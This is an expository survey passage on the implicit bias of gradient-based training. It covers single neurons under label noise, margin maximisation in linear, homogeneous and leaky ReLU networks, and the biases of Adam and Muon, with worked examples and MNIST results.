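All three bounds allow an additional ε that shrinks with more examples. They hold even though the squared error can have many local minima. But the constant in the first bound depends on the smallest slope of the activation. For a sigmoid neuron, the constant is 164 if the inputs have length at most 1, and about two trillion if they have length up to 5.

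These results also provide little information about classification. If inputs and weights have length at most 1, a sigmoid's output is at most about 0.73. With targets 0 and 1, OPT is then at least 0.07 even on separable data.

*Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) removed the dependence on the input length for distributions such as the Gaussian. For sigmoid-shaped activations, adding a small penalty on ‖w‖² eliminates the bad local minima far from the origin. For the ReLU and leaky ReLU, starting gradient descent at zero is enough. In both cases the error is at most a constant times OPT.

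More recent methods go beyond ordinary gradient descent. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) gives a constant-factor guarantee on Gaussian inputs even if the activation is unknown, as long as it never decreases and meets a mild growth condition. These activations include the step function, whose output is the class itself. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) treats data from several groups whose proportions may shift, and bounds the squared distance to the best weights by a constant times OPT, plus ε.

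### Recovering a target neuron

*Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) studies a different problem, in which the labels are the exact real-valued outputs σ(v·x) of a target neuron and the aim is to find v. The paper shows that finding v requires assumptions about both the activation and the inputs. Even with Gaussian inputs, gradient methods are likely to fail for some activations. The paper also proves that, under suitable assumptions, gradient descent started from random weights converges to v with at least some constant probability.

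The margin is irrelevant to this problem. Suppose a sigmoid neuron with weights (1, 2) generates the targets for the two-point example, so that the targets are σ(1) = 0.73 for (1, 0) and σ(4) = 0.98 for (0, 2). Gradient flow on squared error converges to (1, 2) from any start, because no other weights reproduce both outputs. These weights are correct even though their margin is 0.447, half the maximum.

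## How much of this carries over to networks?

Only part of the single-neuron result carries over to networks. In many networks, gradient descent still increases a margin after it has classified every training point correctly, and the weights still converge in direction. But this margin measures the network's output relative to the length of all its weights, so it differs from the distance between the training points and the decision boundary. The limiting direction also satisfies only the first-order conditions for maximizing this margin, so other weights may have a much larger one. Fully connected linear networks and some two-layer leaky ReLU networks provably do better.

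### One extra weight

The smallest step from a neuron to a network is to multiply the neuron's output by a trainable output weight v. For a linear neuron and reflected points, the output is v(w·x), and gradient flow gives

dw/dt = v Σ P_i x_i, dv/dt = Σ P_i (w·x_i),

where P_i is the size of the loss's slope at the i-th output. The product of w with the first equation equals the product of v with the second. Hence ‖w‖² and v² always grow at the same rate, and ‖w‖² − v² stays constant. The same holds for ReLU and leaky ReLU neurons, because for both activations σ(z) equals z times the slope at z.

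If the loss tends to zero, w and v both grow without bound. The constant difference then becomes negligible, and |v|/‖w‖ tends to 1. This tells us which margin the pair maximises. The vector vw acts as the weight vector of an ordinary linear neuron, and

‖w‖² + v² ≥ 2‖vw‖,

with equality exactly when ‖w‖ = |v|. So the smallest total squared length that gives every point an output of at least 1 belongs to the shortest possible vw, which is the hard-margin solution. In the two-point example, vw still tends to the direction (1, ½). Only the path changes. When ‖w‖ = |v|, vw turns half as fast relative to its growth as w does without the output weight.

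With a ReLU, one hidden neuron is no longer enough, because the network's output is either zero or has the sign of the output weight v. It cannot be positive for one class and negative for the other. That requires at least two hidden neurons with output weights of opposite sign.

### Deep linear networks

A fully connected linear network of depth k computes W_k⋯W_1x, where each W_j is a weight matrix and W_k has a single row. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the product W_k⋯W_1 converges to the maximum-margin direction if gradient flow drives the loss to zero. This condition fails for some starting points, such as all weights equal to zero, where the gradient vanishes for k ≥ 2.

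Vardi adds that the matrices below the top layer converge in direction to matrices of rank one. This happens because the conserved quantity in a deep linear network, W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ, stays constant for every pair of neighbouring layers. The top matrix W_k has one row, so W_kᵀW_k has rank one. As the weights grow, W_{k−1} must also approach rank one, and so must each layer below it in turn.

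The result depends on every neuron being connected to every neuron in the next layer. In a diagonal linear network, each input passes through its own chain of k weights, and the network adds up the results. The coefficient β_j of input j is then a product of k weights, whose squares sum to at least k|β_j|^(2/k). The weights with the smallest L2 norm therefore minimise Σ|β_j|^(2/k), which for k = 2 is the L1 norm, as in coordinate descent. Vardi credits Gunasekar and others with showing that gradient flow has this bias.

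The single point (2, 1) with k = 2 shows how slowly the bias can take effect. Let each chain start with one weight equal to a and the other equal to zero. Gradient flow then gives

β₂/β₁ = 1/(2 cosh 2S),

where S is the pull accumulated over time. The ratio starts at ½, the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, and tends to 0, the L1 direction. By the time the exponential loss has fallen to 10⁻¹⁰, the ratio is 0.015 if a = 0.1 but still 0.498 if a = 10. Vardi describes a general result of this kind for diagonal networks: if the initial weights are large relative to the final accuracy, the Euclidean norm describes the outcome better than the asymptotic theory does.

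### The theorem for homogeneous networks

A network with weights θ and output f(θ; x) is homogeneous of order k if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^k. A k-layer ReLU or leaky ReLU network has this property if it has no skip connections and no biases above the first layer. Let q_i = y_i f(θ; x_i) be the signed output for the i-th point. The natural margin is the smallest q_i divided by ‖θ‖^k.

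Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow from the moment the total exponential loss L falls below 1, when every point is necessarily on the correct side. They proved that from then on the smoothed margin

log(1/L)/‖θ‖^k

never falls. It differs from the true margin by at most log n/‖θ‖^k, which tends to zero.

The proof takes a few lines. Homogeneity implies θ·∇q_i = k q_i, and no q_i is below log(1/L), so

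R = ½ d‖θ‖²/dt = k Σ e^(−q_i) q_i ≥ k L log(1/L).

The component of the velocity along θ is R/‖θ‖. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed, which is at least R²/‖θ‖². Dividing by L log(1/L), which is at most R/k, shows that log log(1/L) rises at a rate of at least kR/‖θ‖². Since k log‖θ‖ rises at exactly kR/‖θ‖², the smoothed margin cannot fall.

If θ also turns, the inequality is strict. The margin is bounded, so there must be times when θ hardly turns relative to its growth. At those times θ is almost parallel to the negative gradient, in which the points with the smallest signed outputs dominate. In the limit, these are the KKT conditions of the problem

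minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

Lyu and Li proved that every limit point of θ/‖θ‖, after rescaling, satisfies the KKT conditions of the maximum-margin problem. They also constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which θ/‖θ‖ circles forever without converging. Ji and Telgarsky showed that this can't happen in networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers, because the curve traced by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length.

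The loss falls like 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/k)) and the weights grow like (log t)^(1/k). When k = 1, these are the rates for a single neuron. For gradient descent with finite steps, Lyu and Li also assume that f is twice continuously differentiable away from θ = 0, which excludes ReLU networks.

### A limit that is not the maximum

For a linear neuron, the KKT conditions guarantee the maximum margin because the hard-margin problem is convex. The corresponding problem for a network is generally nonconvex, and Vardi notes that a KKT point may not even be a local optimum.

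An example needs only two hidden ReLU neurons with trainable output weights and two points, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled +1. The first neuron starts with weights (0, 1) and output weight 1. The second starts with weights (0, −1), so it is inactive on both points and never changes. The first neuron has to fit both points alone, and by symmetry its weight vector stays on the vertical axis as it grows.

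When the limit is scaled so that both outputs equal 1, the first neuron has weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, and the second neuron's weights are all zero. This limit satisfies the KKT conditions, and its total squared length is 8. If each neuron instead fitted one point, with its weight vector parallel to that point, the total would be only 3.88.

The limit is not a local optimum either. Adding a small second neuron that points towards (1, ¼) allows the first to shrink, which reduces the total by more than the second neuron adds to it. For example, if the second neuron's weight vector and output weight both have length √0.1, the total drops from 8 to 7.79. Gradient flow can't make this change because the inactive neuron has no gradient.

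The difference also matters in input space. In the limit, each training point is 0.25 from the region where the output is zero. With one neuron per point, this distance would be 1.03.

### Leaky ReLU networks with a linear boundary

A single leaky ReLU neuron treats the two classes differently, but a pair of neurons can cancel this asymmetry. If their weights and output weights are opposite, then

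vσ(w·x) − vσ(−w·x) = v(1 + α)(w·x),

where α is the slope for negative inputs, so together they act as one linear neuron. In 2021 Lyu and others proved that, from small initial weights, gradient flow on a two-layer leaky ReLU network converges to the ordinary maximum-margin hyperplane if the data are linearly separable and symmetric. Symmetric means that for every point x in one class, −x is in the other.

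Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, replaced symmetry with near-orthogonality. They fixed the output weights at ±1/√m, where m is the number of hidden neurons, and trained only the first layer. Their condition is that the smallest squared length of any input is at least

(3/α³) R² n max |x_i·x_j|,

where R is the ratio of the longest input to the shortest and the maximum is over pairs of different points. From any start, gradient flow then converges in direction to the unique global optimum of the network's margin problem. Every training point has the same signed output there. All neurons with positive output weights share one weight vector a, and all those with negative output weights share another, b.

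This makes the decision boundary a hyperplane. With m₊ neurons of the first kind and m₋ of the second, the output is positive exactly when m₊σ(a·x) > m₋σ(b·x). The leaky ReLU is strictly increasing and homogeneous, so this condition is equivalent to (m₊a − m₋b)·x > 0.

The hyperplane need not have the maximum margin in input space, but Frei and colleagues guarantee at least a fraction (κ + α)/2 of it, where κ = √(min(m₊, m₋)/max(m₊, m₋)). When the inputs are exactly orthogonal and have length 1, the hyperplane reaches the maximum margin if m₊ = m₋. With three times as many positive neurons as negative ones, α = 0.1 and classes of equal size, it lies closer to the positive points, so its margin is only 89% of the maximum. The guarantee in that case is 34%.

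For standard normal inputs, the condition on the data requires the dimension to grow roughly like n². Even with α = ½, the constants make the required dimension something like 100 million for 100 training points, though the conclusion may well hold in lower dimensions.

### Several ReLU neurons

For ReLU networks with fixed output weights of both signs, Xu and colleagues assume that the loss tends to zero and that, after some time, no hidden neuron switches on or off at any training point. They group the points by which neurons are active on them and assume that no neuron is active on two groups. The neurons active on each group then train like a single linear neuron. All points in a group have the same label, and the combined weight vector of its neurons converges to the maximum-margin direction for that group alone.

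They conclude that training maximises the distance from each group to the decision boundary, but this does not follow, because the network's boundary depends on the neurons of all the groups. In the earlier example, the positive point is (1, 0) and the negative point is (−½, 1). With one neuron for each point and output weights +1 and −1, the weight vectors converge to the directions of their points, as the theorem predicts. The boundary between the points is then the ray x₂ = 1.75x₁. It is 0.868 from the positive point, closer than the best single hyperplane, which is 0.894 from both points.

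The assumptions are also hard to check in advance, because a ReLU neuron can switch off or keep crossing the border of its active region, as the single-neuron examples showed.

### Margins in trained networks

Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They removed all biases above the first layer to make the network homogeneous. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted all the training images after about 100 epochs (passes through the data). The margin, divided by the product of the layers' norms, kept growing after that but had reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs.

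Dividing the learning rate by the current loss had much the same effect as for a single neuron:

| Epochs | Training loss | Margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.18 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |

The training accuracy was 100% in every row. The margin grew 21-fold, but the test accuracy did not improve. The network did become more robust, as the final network tolerated larger pixel changes than the one after 38 epochs before it misclassified training and test images. These gains were not proportional to the margin, and between 935 and 10,000 epochs they were small or absent for some sizes of pixel change. A larger margin guarantees a larger distance to the boundary only if the output doesn't also become more sensitive to the input.

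The margin also grew in a version of the network with biases in every layer, and in larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Ji and Telgarsky tracked the margin of each CIFAR-10 training image. The margins levelled off in a homogeneous network, as their theorem implies, and also in a DenseNet, which the theorem doesn't cover because of its skip connections and biases.

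### Networks that are not homogeneous

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to networks that become nearly homogeneous as their weights grow. The output must stay within p(‖θ‖) of a homogeneous function of some order M, where p is a polynomial of degree below M. This condition covers networks with biases, skip connections and smooth activations such as softplus and GELU.

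Training must also reach an average exponential loss below e^(−p(‖θ‖))/n. Every signed output of f then exceeds p(‖θ‖). Since f and f_H differ by at most p(‖θ‖), f_H also classifies every point correctly. From then on, a modified version of the margin increases and the weights converge in direction. If the gradients of f and f_H also agree closely enough for large weights, the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions of the margin problem for f_H.

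Lower-order terms therefore don't affect the limiting problem. In the network vσ(w·x + b) + c, multiplying all the parameters by r multiplies the first term by r² but c only by r, so f_H includes the hidden bias b but not the output bias c.

Cai and colleagues point out that their definition excludes normalisation layers and the softmax function, because both have bounded outputs. This also rules out softmax attention layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to standard transformers.

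### Adaptive methods in networks

The choice of optimiser also affects which margin a network maximises. Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that Adam without its stability constant ε leads to a KKT point of the margin problem in the maximum norm. For Muon with exact orthogonalisation, the norm is the largest of the layers' spectral norms. If Muon trains the matrices and Adam trains the remaining weights, as is common, the norm combines the two, and the ratio of the learning rates determines their relative influence.

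These theorems assume more than the ones for gradient flow. The learning rate must shrink faster than t^(1/k−1), but its integral over time must be infinite, and the network must be smooth. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the weights converge in direction to a positive margin, which Ji and Telgarsky proved for gradient flow. The results extend to ReLU networks if the hidden neurons eventually stop switching on and off, but this did not appear to happen in Gronich and Vardi's experiments with two-layer ReLU networks.

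In those experiments, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even digits from odd ones on 2,048 MNIST images, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent gave the largest Euclidean margin, Signum and Adam the largest maximum-norm margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. The pattern was the same for squared ReLU activations, which the theorems cover, and for ordinary ReLUs. The cosine between the current weights and the final ones stayed above 0.99 throughout the second half of training.

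For Adam they used ε = 10⁻²⁰, far below the usual 10⁻⁸, to keep it negligible next to the gradients. They cite a 2021 analysis by Wang and others of a version of Adam without momentum but with a fixed ε. That version is biased towards the Euclidean margin in homogeneous networks, as it is for a single neuron.
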